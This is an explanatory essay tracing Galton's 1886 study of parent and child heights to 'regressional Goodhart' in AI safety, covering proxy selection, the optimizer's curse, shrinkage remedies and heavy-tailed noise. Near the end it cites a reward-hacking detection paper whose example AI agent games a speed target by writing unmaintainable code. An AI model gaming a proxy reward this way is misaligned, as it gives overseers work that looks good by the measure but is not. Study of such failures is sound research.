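# Galton's regression to the mean and regressional Goodhart

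## What Galton found about the heights of parents and children

Regression to the mean is a statistical effect in which, when two quantities are imperfectly correlated, cases that are extreme on one are, on average, less extreme on the other. The English polymath Francis Galton described it in *Regression Towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), using the heights of parents and their grown children. His study matters to AI developers because they also need to know what to expect from cases selected for being extreme. For example, a developer who picks the best-scoring answer out of a hundred wants to know how good it will turn out to be.

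The goal is whatever one wants to be high, such as how good an answer really is. Usually nobody can measure the goal directly, so developers choose by a proxy, a measurable quantity used in its place. One common proxy is the score from a reward model, which developers train to predict which AI outputs people prefer and then use to train an AI or select its outputs. Economists call the trouble with proxies Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that a regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Writers on AI safety use Galton's statistics to explain one form of the law, regressional Goodhart, in which choosing for a high proxy also means choosing for errors that inflate it.

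The standard deviation measures how widely a set of numbers spreads. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Human heights come close to a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell-shaped curve in which about 68 per cent of cases lie within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95 per cent within two. Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other. At 1 every point lies on a rising line, and at 0 a straight line is no help in predicting one quantity from the other. Galton used the "probable" deviation, the distance from the mean within which half of all cases fall. In a normal distribution it is about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

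### From sweet peas to family records

Galton first observed the effect in plants, and lectured on it at the Royal Institution in London in February 1877. He had sorted sweet-pea seeds by weight into seven classes and sent friends, from Nairn in Scotland to Cornwall, sets of seven packets, each with ten seeds of equal weight. The friends sowed each packet in its own bed and posted back the ripe seeds. Parent seeds 0.21 inches across produced seeds averaging 0.175 inches, while parent seeds 0.15 inches across produced seeds averaging 0.153 inches. Over the whole range, the average diameter of the offspring rose only about a third as much as that of the parents.

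Galton's evidence from seeds was not very secure. He admitted that he had too little data on the smallest seeds, which were poor and rather infertile. In *Life of Francis Galton*, the statistician Karl Pearson later questioned whether the size of a single seed fairly represents a parent plant, and whether Galton had good reason to assume that offspring were equally variable whatever the parent. Pearson also noticed that Galton published nothing more on the subject for eight years, and took this as a sign of private doubts.

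Galton wanted human data, so he offered prizes for family records. He left this particular inquiry out of the prospectus so that it would not influence what families reported. Families entered their details in an album called *Record of Family Faculties*. *Galton's family data on human stature* (Hanley, 2004) describes the notebook in which the heights were recorded, family by family. Only one completed album remains among Galton's papers, because he sent the others back.

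Galton had records of 205 couples and their adult children, who numbered 930 in his text and 928 in his table. He multiplied every female height by 1.08 to put women on the men's scale, then averaged each father's height with the mother's adjusted height to get what he called the mid-parent height. (The person hired to do the sums first used a slightly different factor by mistake, which barely changed the result.) The average height was 68¼ inches, and half the population was within 1.7 inches of it, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.5 inches.

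The measurements were rough. Galton estimated that any single height had an even chance of being off by more than two-thirds of an inch, partly because he often could not tell whether people had kept their shoes on. Pearson particularly doubted the women's heights. In Galton's data, the correlation is about 0.40 between fathers and sons but only 0.28 between mothers and daughters. Pearson attributed this difference to high heels and piled-up hair, and later, better data did not show it.

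One feature of the data matters for the arithmetic. Galton counted the marriages between tall and short people and found 32, against 27 in which both partners were tall or both short. Height, then, had little to do with who married whom, and a mid-parent height is in effect the average of two unrelated heights. Such averages spread less than single heights do, by a factor of the square root of 2. Half of the mid-parents therefore lay within about 1.2 inches of the average, where for individuals the figure was 1.7. (Galton's text has "multiplied" at this point where his own numbers require division.)

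### Two-thirds in one direction, one-third in the other

Galton grouped the children by their mid-parents' height, in one-inch intervals, and found the median height of each group, which half its members exceed.

| Mid-parent height (inches) | Number of children | Median height of the children (inches) |
|---|---|---|
| 72.5 | 19 | 72.2 |
| 71.5 | 43 | 69.9 |
| 70.5 | 68 | 69.5 |
| 69.5 | 183 | 68.9 |
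| 68.5 | 219 | 68.2 |
| 67.5 | 211 | 67.6 |
| 66.5 | 78 | 67.2 |
| 65.5 | 66 | 66.7 |
| 64.5 | 23 | 65.8 |

He drew a straight line through these medians and derived from it the law that, on average, children deviate from the population average by two-thirds as much as their mid-parents do. This fraction is the regression ratio. If the mid-parents are 4 inches above average, we should expect the children to be about 2.7 inches above it. Individual rows can differ considerably from this ratio. The top row shows hardly any regression, but it includes only 19 children of six couples, and in the three rows beneath it the ratio is closer to a half. The overall slope is better supported, since *Galton's Family Heights Data Revisited* (2015) also finds a slope of about two-thirds using the standard modern method of least squares.

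The same table can also be read by columns, starting from the children. People 4 inches above average have mid-parents who are on average only about 1.3 inches above average, a ratio of one-third. Galton saw that this ratio can't be found by inverting the two-thirds ratio of children's deviations to their mid-parents'. Inverting it would give three-halves, which is four and a half times larger and would put the mid-parents 6 inches above average.

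The reason is that far more children had mid-parents of near-average height than very tall ones. Forty-one children in the table fall in the class at 72.2 inches, some 4 inches above average. Only 8 of them had mid-parents of 72 inches or more, while 11 had mid-parents between 69 and 70 inches, barely above average. Mid-parents of 72 to 73 inches were much likelier to have a child of this height: 7 of their 19 children (37 per cent) reached it, against 11 of the 183 children (6 per cent) in the 69-to-70 group. But the 69-to-70 group was so much larger that it still produced more of these children. Running the calculation backwards to get three-halves would be correct only if the mid-parents' height determined the child's exactly.

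The two ratios differ from each other for a duller reason. Galton measured everything in inches, and mid-parents spread less than children. Bland and Altman (1994), in *Statistic Notes*, give the general rule: the regression ratio equals the correlation, r, multiplied by the standard deviation of the quantity one predicts and divided by the standard deviation of the quantity one predicts from. The children's standard deviation is √2 times the mid-parents', so

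- predicting children from mid-parents: r × √2 = 2/3
- predicting mid-parents from children: r ÷ √2 = 1/3

Both lines give r ≈ 0.47. The product of the two ratios gives the same result, since the spreads cancel and leave r² = 2/9. The asymmetry disappears when each group's heights are measured in its own standard deviations. Mid-parents 4 inches above average are 2.24 standard deviations above it, and their children are on average 1.06 above. Children 4 inches above average are 1.59 standard deviations above it, and their mid-parents are on average 0.75 above. In both cases a little under half of the deviation remains. Pearson thought that Galton was "slightly puzzled here" because he had not fully realised that each quantity needs its own unit of variability.

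Galton smoothed his table of heights by adding up the entries in each block of four neighbouring cells, then joined the points of equal value, as a weather map joins points of equal pressure. The lines formed a set of ellipses, one inside another, all centred on 68¼ inches for both generations. The points where horizontal lines just touch the ellipses gave him the ratio of two-thirds, and the points where vertical lines touch them gave one-third, so both ratios belonged to a single pattern. To check this, he wrote the problem out without any mention of heredity and sent it to J. Hamilton Dickson, a mathematician at Cambridge. He gave Dickson only the spread of the population, the spread of children around the value predicted from their mid-parents' height, and the regression ratio.

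The notes to the plates in Galton's *Regression Towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* compare Dickson's calculations with Galton's measurements. Dickson calculated that the ellipses' long and short axes should be in the ratio 10 to 5.35, where Galton had measured 10 to 5.1, and that the ellipses should tilt by 26°36′, where Galton had measured 25°. Dickson's figure for the reverse ratio was 6/17.6, or 0.34, compared with Galton's one-third. Galton was delighted. Pearson never understood why Galton had needed Dickson, since the answer follows from two facts Galton already knew. The heights of mid-parents are normally distributed, and so are the heights of the children of any given mid-parents, centred on the regressed value.

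### Why the population does not bunch up

People do not all end up the same height after many generations, even though the children of both tall and short parents tend to be closer to the average than their parents are. This is because the two-thirds ratio applies to the averages of groups, and individual children scatter widely around their group's average. Half of the children with similar mid-parents were more than 1.5 inches from the height that the ratio predicts.

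Galton traced the spread through one generation in steps. It starts at 1.7 inches. Averaging people into couples brings it down to 1.2, and regression by two-thirds brings it down again to 0.8. The children's scatter of 1.5 then widens it. Independent sources of variation combine by their squares, so the condition for a population whose spread stays the same is

v²·p²/2 + f² = p²

where v is the regression ratio, p the spread of the population and f the scatter of children around their predicted height. With Galton's values, v = 2/3, p = 1.7 and f = 1.5, the left side comes to 0.64 + 2.25 = 2.89, and the right side to 1.7² = 2.89. He had estimated the three quantities separately, so the agreement is a real check on his figures. Had there been no regression (v = 1), the spread would have grown from 1.7 to about 1.9 inches in one generation. Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to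 the mean*, makes the same point without the algebra: unless extremes regress, the distribution has to widen.

This also answers an objection in *Galton's Family Heights Data Revisited*, which calls Galton's observation questionable because regressing mid-parents on children would suggest the opposite, that human stature is becoming more dispersed. Neither regression line alone can show that a population is converging or dispersing, because each leaves out the scatter around the line, which Galton had taken into account.

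Stigler (2010), in *Darwin, Galton and the Statistical Enlightenment*, credits Galton's address of September 1885, in which he first presented these findings, with solving a puzzle left over from Darwin's *Origin of Species*. The puzzle is how offspring can keep varying around their parents while the population as a whole stays as varied as before. Stigler later argued in a book that regression to the mean is the whole solution. Krashniak and Lamm, in *Was regression to the mean really the solution to Darwin's problem with heredity?*, object that regression follows from a stable spread but does not guarantee one, since variation could grow or die out under other conceivable forms of inheritance. They seem to be right. Galton's equation gives the condition that inheritance has to meet to keep the spread stable, but Mendelian genetics was needed to explain why inheritance meets it.

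### Wine, water and pulse rates

Galton explained the two-thirds by supposing that a child inherits partly from its parents and partly from more distant ancestors. The further back the ancestors are, the more of them there are and the closer their average is to the whole population's. He reasoned that their contribution therefore dilutes the parents' difference from the average, just as adding a fixed proportion of water weakens any wine by the same fraction. He concluded that the law "might have been deductively foreseen".

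Galton's finding has held up, but his explanation for it has not. The effect also occurs in reverse. Tall people have mid-parents closer to the average than they are themselves, which inheritance can't explain because parents don't inherit from their children. The effect also appears where heredity plays no part. *Errors of Measurement* (Bland, 2017) uses the pulse rates of 185 students, each measured by two other students in the same class. The first and second readings averaged 72.6 and 73.3 beats per minute, with nearly equal spreads. Students whose first reading was between 55 and 65 averaged 66.2 on the second, while those whose second reading was in that range averaged 65 on the first.

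Regression to the mean requires only a correlation below 1. For example, each reading might be the sum of a part shared with the other reading and a part that isn't. People whose first reading is very high will mostly be high on both parts. On the second reading, the shared part remains but the new unshared part adds nothing on average, so the group's average is closer to the mean. If the relation is linear, as it is for normal distributions like Galton's, people k standard deviations above average on one quantity will on average be r × k standard deviations above average on the other, where r is the correlation. This is less than k whenever r is between 0 and 1.

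The part of height that parents and children do not share includes the effects of gene shuffling, differences in upbringing, and measurement errors. Galton was confident that no amount of unbiased inaccuracy could account for his results, but his own estimate of the errors implies that they account for some of the regression. If the errors were independent from person to person, they made up about 15 per cent of the variance in recorded heights (two-thirds squared, divided by 1.7 squared). With perfect measurements, the ratio would then have been nearer 0.79 than 0.67, so measurement error may have produced roughly a third of the regression he found.

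In his 1889 book *Natural Inheritance*, Galton still explained regression by ancestry and by the idea that each type of creature has a stable form to which its offspring return. Later writers often credit him with the purely statistical explanation, but it came in the early 1900s from the biometricians, a school of researchers who applied statistics to heredity.

Galton's interest in heredity was practical and, by present standards, ugly. In 1883 he had coined the word "eugenics" for a programme of improving human stock by helping what he took to be the more suitable races and families to outbreed the rest. He wanted to pay able couples to marry early and have children. Regression was awkward for this programme because the children of exceptionally gifted parents tend to be less exceptional than their parents, a loss Galton called a "succession-tax". (Breeders now allow for this with the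 breeder's equation, which forecasts the gain from choosing parents.) Galton insisted that a gifted pair is still much more likely than a mediocre pair to have gifted children. But he added that the ablest child of one gifted pair will probably be less able than the ablest among all the children of very many mediocre pairs.

In Galton's table, fourteen children fell into the tallest class. Four of them had mid-parents of 72 to 73 inches. That group had only 19 children, so a child in it was nearly eight times as likely to be in the tallest class as a child of mid-parents between 69 and 70 inches. But the 69-to-70 group had 183 children and supplied five of the fourteen. The few couples with a mid-parent height above 73 inches supplied none.

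## How choosing by a noisy measure overstates the gain

A developer who keeps the best-scoring of a hundred answers is in much the same position as someone who picks tall couples from Galton's table and forecasts their children's heights. The forecast will usually be too high if it assumes that the whole deviation carries over. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named the developer's version of the problem regressional Goodhart in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a post of December 2017 that sorts the failures of proxies into four mechanisms. (The other three involve extreme conditions, interventions that break a causal link, and adversaries.)

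Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, give a simple model:

M = G + noise

The proxy M is the goal G plus normally distributed noise that is unrelated to G. We can assume the noise has a mean of zero, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change which candidate is chosen. A candidate with a very high M probably has a high G, but it probably also got lucky with the noise, so its G tends to be lower than its M. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of the work, uses U = V + X for the same model.

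To work out how much smaller G will be, we also need to know how the goal varies. Suppose that it follows a normal distribution too. The average goal for each value of the proxy then lies on a straight line, whose slope is the covariance of the two (a measure of how far they vary together) divided by the variance of the proxy (its standard deviation squared). The goal and the proxy have nothing in common except the goal itself, so their covariance is simply Var(G). The variances of unrelated quantities add, so the variance of the proxy is Var(G) + Var(noise). This gives

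expected deviation of the goal = deviation of the proxy × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

The fraction on the right is the regression ratio. If the goal and the noise have equal variance, the ratio is one-half, and on average half of any candidate's measured lead over the mean comes from the noise.

### The best of a hundred

Let the goal have a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 0.5. The regression ratio is then 1/1.5, or two-thirds, the same as Galton's. The scores have a standard deviation of √1.5, about 1.22. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top scorer among 100 candidates will average about 3.07 above the mean. About 2.05 of that comes from the goal and 1.02 from the noise.

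The candidate that is truly best has a goal of about 2.51, so the winner is 0.46 worse than the best available. The winner's score also overstates its quality by 1.02. This overstatement is a forecasting error, and it does harm only if someone relies on the forecast, for example to decide whether the answer is good enough to use. The shortfall of 0.46 is a real loss of quality, but the developer could not have avoided it with the information in the scores. *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that the candidate with the highest proxy is still the one to choose, because no other has a higher expected goal.

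Selection pressure increases both losses, as the averages for different numbers of candidates show:

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's goal | Noise in the winner's score | Goal of the truly best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.88 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.07 | 2.05 | 1.02 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.97 | 2.65 | 1.32 | 3.24 |

The noise always makes up a third of the winning score, however many candidates there are. The winner's goal also keeps rising, so a developer who looks through more candidates gets a better answer, though not as much better as the scores suggest. (With heavy-tailed noise this need not be true.)

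### How far Galton's heights fit the model

Galton's families have the same regression ratio as this example, but a child's height is not a component of its parents' height in the way that the goal is a component of the proxy in the model. This matters when predicting the proxy from the goal. Candidates whose goal is exactly 2 have noise that averages zero, so their scores average 2 and do not regress. In Galton's data, heights regress in both directions, even when measured in inches rather than standard deviations.

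In both cases, if each variable is measured in standard deviations from its mean, the expected value of either one is the correlation times the value of the other. The correlation is 0.82 in the example but only 0.47 in Galton's data. The two cases share a ratio of two-thirds in the original units only because mid-parents vary less than children, while a noisy proxy varies more than its goal.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* also describes a looser version of the idea, for proxies that correlate with the goal but are not estimates of it. A typical member of the top 1 per cent by proxy scores lower on the goal than a typical member of the top 1 per cent by goal. Galton's heights fit this version, as does Garrabrant's example of height as a proxy for basketball skill.

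In genetics, the breeding value fits the stricter model. It is the part of a trait that a parent passes on, on average, to its offspring. The rest of the trait comes from the environment and from gene combinations that break up in reproduction. So the breeding value is the goal, the parent's measured height is the proxy, and everything else is noise. The textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* gives the predicted breeding value as the parent's deviation from the mean multiplied by the heritability, h², which is the variance of breeding values divided by the variance of the trait. This is the same formula as for regressional Goodhart, with different symbols.

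If relatives resemble each other only through the genes they pass on, the slope of Galton's line from mid-parents to children is h². The slope for a single parent should then be half of h², or one-third. Galton inferred the same figure in *Natural Inheritance* and disregarded his direct measurement of about two-fifths as less reliable.

Galton studied couples as he found them, but a breeder decides which parents reproduce. The breeder's equation forecasts the result:

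R = h²S

S is the amount by which the chosen parents exceed the population average, and R is the amount by which their offspring exceed it. The equation holds only if the line relating offspring to parents is straight and stays the same once the breeder starts choosing. If the line curves, two sets of parents with the same average can have offspring with different averages.

LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* describes a long-running experiment on corn in Illinois. In 1897 the corn had an average oil content of 4.78 per cent. The 24 plants that the breeders chose averaged 5.2 per cent, and their offspring averaged 5.1. The chosen plants were therefore 0.42 points above the original average (S) and their offspring 0.32 points above it (R), which makes h² about 0.76. Roughly a quarter of the apparent gain disappeared. The breeders still raised the oil content from 4.7 per cent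 in 1896 to 22.1 per cent in 2004. Regression reduced the apparent gain in each generation but did not undo earlier gains, because the offspring inherited the genes and the breeders measured and chose again from a higher average.

### How the idea reached AI safety

Manheim and Garrabrant do not cite Galton. Apart from Garrabrant's own post, their source for regressional Goodhart is Gregory Lewis's *Why the tails come apart*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2014. Lewis asked why the tennis players with the fastest serves are not the very best players, and why the richest people are not the very cleverest. One possible answer is that too much of a useful trait can be harmful. Great height, for instance, might make a basketball player less agile. Lewis thought such trade-offs were common, but doubted that they explained every case.

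His more general answer starts from a scatter plot of two correlated quantities. The points form a tilted ellipse, and its rightmost point is not its highest. Galton had drawn the same figure in 1886.

Lewis then explains the ellipse with a toy model in which wealth depends equally on two unrelated traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. Suppose 10 people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence and about 500 are 3 above. Both groups are average in conscientiousness, so the more intelligent group is richer on average. But the most conscientious of the 10 will be only about 1.5 standard deviations above average in that trait, while the most conscientious of the 500 will be about 3 above. The two traits therefore add up to 5.5 for the richest person in the small group and 6 for the richest in the large one. Galton's remark about the ablest child of a gifted couple rests on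 the same reasoning.

The argument explains why the candidate who scores highest on a proxy is often not the best one, but it gives no reason to choose anyone else. Lewis notes that someone who is 6'11" is still a better bet at basketball than someone who is 6'4". There is probably a better player among the many shorter people, but height alone isn't enough to identify that player.

In his post, and in the version on his own site, *Why the tails come apart* (2015), Lewis mistakenly writes that an R-square of 0.5 turns a deviation of +4 standard deviations on one quantity into an expected +2 on the other. That result requires a correlation of 0.5. R-square is the correlation squared, or 0.25 here, so the first quantity accounts for a quarter of the variance in the second. With an R-square of 0.5, the correlation would be 0.71 and the expected deviation about +2.8.

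Lewis mentions regression to the mean and the winner's curse as instances of his effect. *Goodhart Taxonomy* lists both as examples of regressional Goodhart, along with the optimizer's curse and Lewis's "tails come apart". AI safety researchers therefore seem to have picked up Galton's idea secondhand, as a familiar piece of statistics. The breeders' equation has a more direct link to Galton. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* traces elements of it to Pearson's writings of 1903.

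### The optimizer's curse

The winner's curse is this effect in bidding. The contractor who bids lowest for a job has probably underestimated the cost, and may lose money on it. The optimizer's curse is the corresponding effect in choosing among options. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman traces the term to a 2006 paper by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler. Their example is an executive whose analysts recommend an investment with a large expected value. Even if the analysts' estimates are unbiased, an executive who always takes the option with the highest estimate will be disappointed on average, since options tend to rank highest partly because the analysts overestimated them.

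*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook calculation for an extreme case in which every option is really worth zero. The highest estimate is on average 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error above zero with three options, and about two with thirty. Var(G) is then zero in the formula for regressional Goodhart, and the winner's whole lead is noise.

Smith and Winkler also simulated three options whose true values are evenly spaced. Their original figures for the disappointment were too low because of an error in the simulation. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give the right ones, again in standard deviations of the estimation error:

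| Gap between neighbouring options | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The disappointment is greatest in the first row, where the options are equally good and the executive loses nothing by the choice itself. Gelman likewise says of the curse in general that the naive estimate of what a decision will bring is too optimistic, even though the optimizer is not deciding badly.

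### Remedies

A better proxy reduces both losses. In the best-of-100 example, the developer could score every candidate twice, with independent errors, and average the two scores. This would halve the noise variance to 0.25. The winner's expected goal would rise from 2.05 to 2.24, and the expected noise in its score would fall from 1.02 to 0.56. Doubling the number of candidates to 200 would raise the expected goal by the same amount but also raise the expected noise to 1.12.

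If the proxy cannot be improved, the developer can still correct the forecast. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, sum up this remedy as "just use Bayes". Bayesian estimation combines the score with a prior, which is a view of how the goal varies among candidates. With normal distributions, this means multiplying the score's deviation by the regression ratio, which shrinks the winner's 3.07 to an accurate 2.05. A developer who knows the two variances can therefore remove the inflated estimate, but may still miss the best option. Manheim and Garrabrant's statement that regressional Goodhart "cannot be avoided" is true only of this second problem.

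Picking the option with the highest correctly shrunken estimate brings no expected disappointment. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* objected that shrinking only produces a new batch of estimates, which might suffer from the same problem. Smith and Winkler's paper explains why they don't. An ordinary unbiased estimate is right on average among options with the same true value. But the person choosing knows the estimate and not the true value, and so needs a figure that is right on average among options with the same estimate. Galton read his table in these same two directions. A correctly shrunken estimate is right on average in the second, among options with the same estimate.

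Shrinking doesn't usually change which option comes first. If all the candidates share the same prior and the same normal noise, it reduces every deviation by the same fraction and leaves their order alone. The order can change when some scores are noisier than others. Take a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and two candidates:

- a score of 3 with noise variance 4 shrinks to 3 × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.6
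- a score of 1.5 with noise variance 0.25 shrinks to 1.5 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 1.2

The candidate with half the score is the better choice. Another commenter on the same post illustrated this with ten boxes of coins. One box had an exact label that read 50. The labels on the other nine could be wrong by up to 19 coins either way, and the highest read 60, but all nine boxes held 45 coins.

There is an exception when the noise is far from normal. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a goal with variance 1 and a proxy that adds or subtracts 10 with equal probability. A score of 11 then almost certainly means a goal of 1, while a score of −8 almost certainly means a goal of 2. Someone who takes the highest score ignores the half of the candidates that lost 10 points. With 100 candidates, this gets an expected goal of about 2.25, whereas Bayesian estimation gets almost the full 2.51, even though every candidate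 has the same kind of noise.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that Bayes is hard to use in practice because the calculation is often too large to carry out and its result can be trusted only if the prior gives some weight to the way the world really is. Even a modest mistake about the noise can distort the estimate. A developer who believed that the noise variance was 0.25 when it was really 0.5 would shrink the winning score of 3.07 only to 2.46, and would still overestimate the winner by 0.41.

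A second measure with independent error avoids the need for a prior. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends choosing with one proxy and estimating the winner's value with another, as machine-learning researchers do when they hold back some of their data for testing. In the best-of-100 example, the winner's second score would average 2.05, because the luck that helped it win would not carry over to the second measure. Averaging the two scores would still overstate the winner's value, since the first score is too high. Using the second score to choose among several finalists would also overstate it, since that would be a new selection on noise. The errors must also be independent. If they had a correlation of 0.5, half of the winner's noise would carry over, and its second score would average 2.56.

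Holding back data leaves less for making the choice. Cross-fitting reduces this loss by using each part of the data in turn to choose and the rest to estimate. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate the value of a selected winner, finds that cross-fitting works best when the options are similar, which is also where Smith and Winkler's figures show the most disappointment. When the options differ moderately, methods that repeatedly resample the data often have a smaller average squared error.

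## Whether it is really Goodhart's law, and when it does serious harm

With normal noise, the highest-scoring candidate is still the best one to choose, and a developer who knows the variances can correct the forecast. It is fair to ask whether such a mild effect belongs under Goodhart's law at all. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant uses basketball to separate it from the three other ways in which a proxy can fail:

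- Regressional: height helps, but a random seven-footer is probably not as good as the best player, who is only 6'3".
- Extremal: Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", would have struggled to play because he needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: someone who wants to be taller notices that height goes with basketball skill and starts practising basketball.
- Adversarial: people who hope to play professionally lie about their height.

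The causal kind disappears if one only picks among existing cases and does not change the proxy. The extremal kind disappears when goal and proxy are jointly normal, because the pattern is then the same at the extremes as in the middle. Regressional Goodhart remains under both conditions. Garrabrant illustrates the extremal kind with a normal distribution of two correlated quantities that excludes everything outside a large circle. Selecting for a high proxy at first finds higher values of the goal, but with enough candidates the winner lies near the point on the circle where the proxy is highest and the goal is only average.

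Garrabrant calls regressional Goodhart "by far the most benign" of the four mechanisms, while the 2018 paper with Manheim warns that "it cannot be avoided". These claims are compatible because the first is about how much harm the effect does and the second is about how often it occurs. Garrabrant's post makes both points, since it also says that the effect is the hardest to avoid, appearing whenever the proxy and goal differ at all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, takes a similarly moderate view of all four mechanisms, stating that they don't imply that every proxy becomes harmful or that stronger optimization always makes things worse.

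### The case against the name

A forum user writing as Grue_Slinky argued in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* (2019) that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart's law. The argument has three steps:

1. In both of its usual wordings, the law describes a change for the worse. Either a measure stops being good once people target it, or a statistical regularity collapses under pressure.
2. Suppose that goal and proxy are imperfectly correlated, that a higher proxy always means a higher goal on average, and that none of the other three mechanisms is at work. The proxy is then as good a guide at the top as it was elsewhere.
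3. So nothing has collapsed. People who choose by height miss the best player only because height was an imperfect measure from the start, which is obvious even to someone who has never heard of Goodhart.

Grue_Slinky considered either dropping the regressional kind and keeping the other three, or widening the definition of Goodhart's law. Grue_Slinky preferred a narrower definition, which counts only failures beyond the error that any imperfect correlation makes inevitable. The post concedes that "regressional Goodhart" might be a sensible name for the fact that even highly correlated quantities leave more error than people expect, because Lewis's observation that the highest values of two correlated quantities often don't coincide is arguably unintuitive.

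Does the effect at least meet the 2018 paper's own definition? Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimization causes "a collapse of the statistical relationship" between goal and proxy. The answer depends on which statistic one looks at. In the earlier example, where the goal has variance 1 and the noise 0.5, the figures are:

| | All candidates | Top 1% by proxy |
|---|---|---|
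| Correlation between proxy and goal | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Expected goal gained per extra unit of proxy | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Standard deviation of the proxy | 1.22 | 0.38 |
| Standard deviation of the goal around its predicted value | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The correlation halves among the top scorers, but each extra unit of proxy still raises the expected goal by two-thirds of a unit. The correlation falls only because the top scores are close together, while the goals vary around their predicted values as much as before. Any group with scores this close together, even a mediocre one, would show the same correlation of 0.40. Statisticians call this range restriction. Grue_Slinky mentioned it in passing but doubted that Garrabrant had it in mind.

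The lower correlation makes the proxy a poor way to rank finalists. The proxy accounts for two-thirds of the variance in the goal among all candidates but only about 16 per cent among the top 1 per cent. Still, the objection seems right that selection has not damaged the proxy.

The difference matters for anyone who uses correlation to detect Goodhart's law. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on AI models for legal reasoning, uses a running correlation between proxy reward and true reward as one diagnostic. The correlation should stay near 1, and the paper treats a drift towards 0 or below as a sign of Goodhart's law. But the correlation could also fall merely because training had made the outputs' scores more alike. Another diagnostic in the paper is closer to the slope. It compares how far the two rewards have risen since the start of training, given how they moved together in the first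 tenth.

Some recent papers include the falling correlation in the definition of regressional Goodhart. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, define it as a correlation that holds on the training distribution but degrades under optimization pressure. Their example is an AI agent that is told to "make it fast" and, under hard optimization, writes fast but unmaintainable code. This isn't the original meaning, and the example looks more like extremal Goodhart, because speed and quality go together under normal effort and conflict only when the agent pushes speed very far. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes the taxonomy more loosely, as separating "benign proxy drift" from optimization that targets the gap between proxy and goal. However, Garrabrant's model of regressional Goodhart doesn't involve any drift.

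Manheim replied to Grue_Slinky in a comment, mostly by pointing to other writing. He wrote that his existing work either conceded the post's points or addressed them. He added that the 2018 paper had drawn the connection to Lewis's idea more clearly, and that a newer series of posts might clarify how the regressional and extremal kinds differ. He didn't answer the argument that nothing collapses in that comment.

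The objection is hard to dispute on historical grounds. Garrabrant considers the adversarial kind the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law, and the 2018 paper's categories "do not match what was originally discussed", according to one of its own footnotes.

### When the noise has heavy tails

A stronger reply is that the second step of the objection depends on the kind of noise. If the goal and the noise are normal and independent, a higher score always means a higher expected value of the goal, but this isn't true for some other kinds of noise.

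Suppose that the goal is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and that the noise exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x of at least 1. To score above 10, a good candidate needs noise above 9, which has a probability of 1/81. A bad candidate needs noise above 11, which has a probability of 1/121. Good candidates therefore outnumber bad ones above this threshold by 121 to 81, and the expected goal is (121 − 81)/(121 + 81), or about 0.20. For any threshold t of 2 or more, the same calculation gives 2t/(t² + 1):

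| Score above | Share of candidates | Expected goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.02 |

A developer who keeps slightly more than half of the candidates does four times as well as one who keeps the top 1 per cent. With standard normal noise, the expected goal is about 0.98 among candidates scoring above 2. This is because a good candidate needs noise above 1 to score that high, which happens 16 per cent of the time, while a bad one needs noise above 3, which happens about 0.1 per cent of the time. The expected goal gets closer to 1 as the threshold rises.

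In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both results. They study how the expected goal of the candidates above a threshold changes as the threshold rises without limit. Both theorems assume that the noise is independent of the goal, so knowing one doesn't help you predict the other.

Their Theorem 5 is about heavy-tailed noise. It has three further conditions:

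- The goal has a finite mean.
- The noise is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. The chance that two independent draws add up to more than some very high level is then about twice the chance that a single draw exceeds it, because a huge sum nearly always comes from one huge draw.
- The goal has a sufficiently lighter tail than the noise. For some power p greater than 1, the chance that the goal exceeds t, multiplied by tᵖ, becomes negligible beside the chance that the noise exceeds t.

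Under these conditions, as selection gets stronger, the expected goal value of the selected candidates approaches the average for all candidates. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", though it means only that very strong selection does no better than choosing at random.

The proof considers three ways a candidate could pass a very high threshold. The goal could supply nearly the whole score, but the noise is much more likely to do so because its tail is heavier. Both could supply a large part, but that takes two rare events instead of one. The candidates that pass therefore mostly have ordinary goals and enormous noise. The tail of the noise is so flat this far out that a slightly better goal hardly improves a candidate's chances. In the toy case, a good candidate needs noise above 99 to pass a threshold of 100 and a bad one needs noise above 101, and the two probabilities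 differ by only 4 per cent.

Theorem 6 covers noise with very light tails. It requires the chance of noise above t + 1 to become negligible compared with the chance of noise above t as t grows, which is true of normal noise. If the goal also has a finite mean and no upper limit, its expected value among the selected candidates grows without limit as selection becomes stricter.

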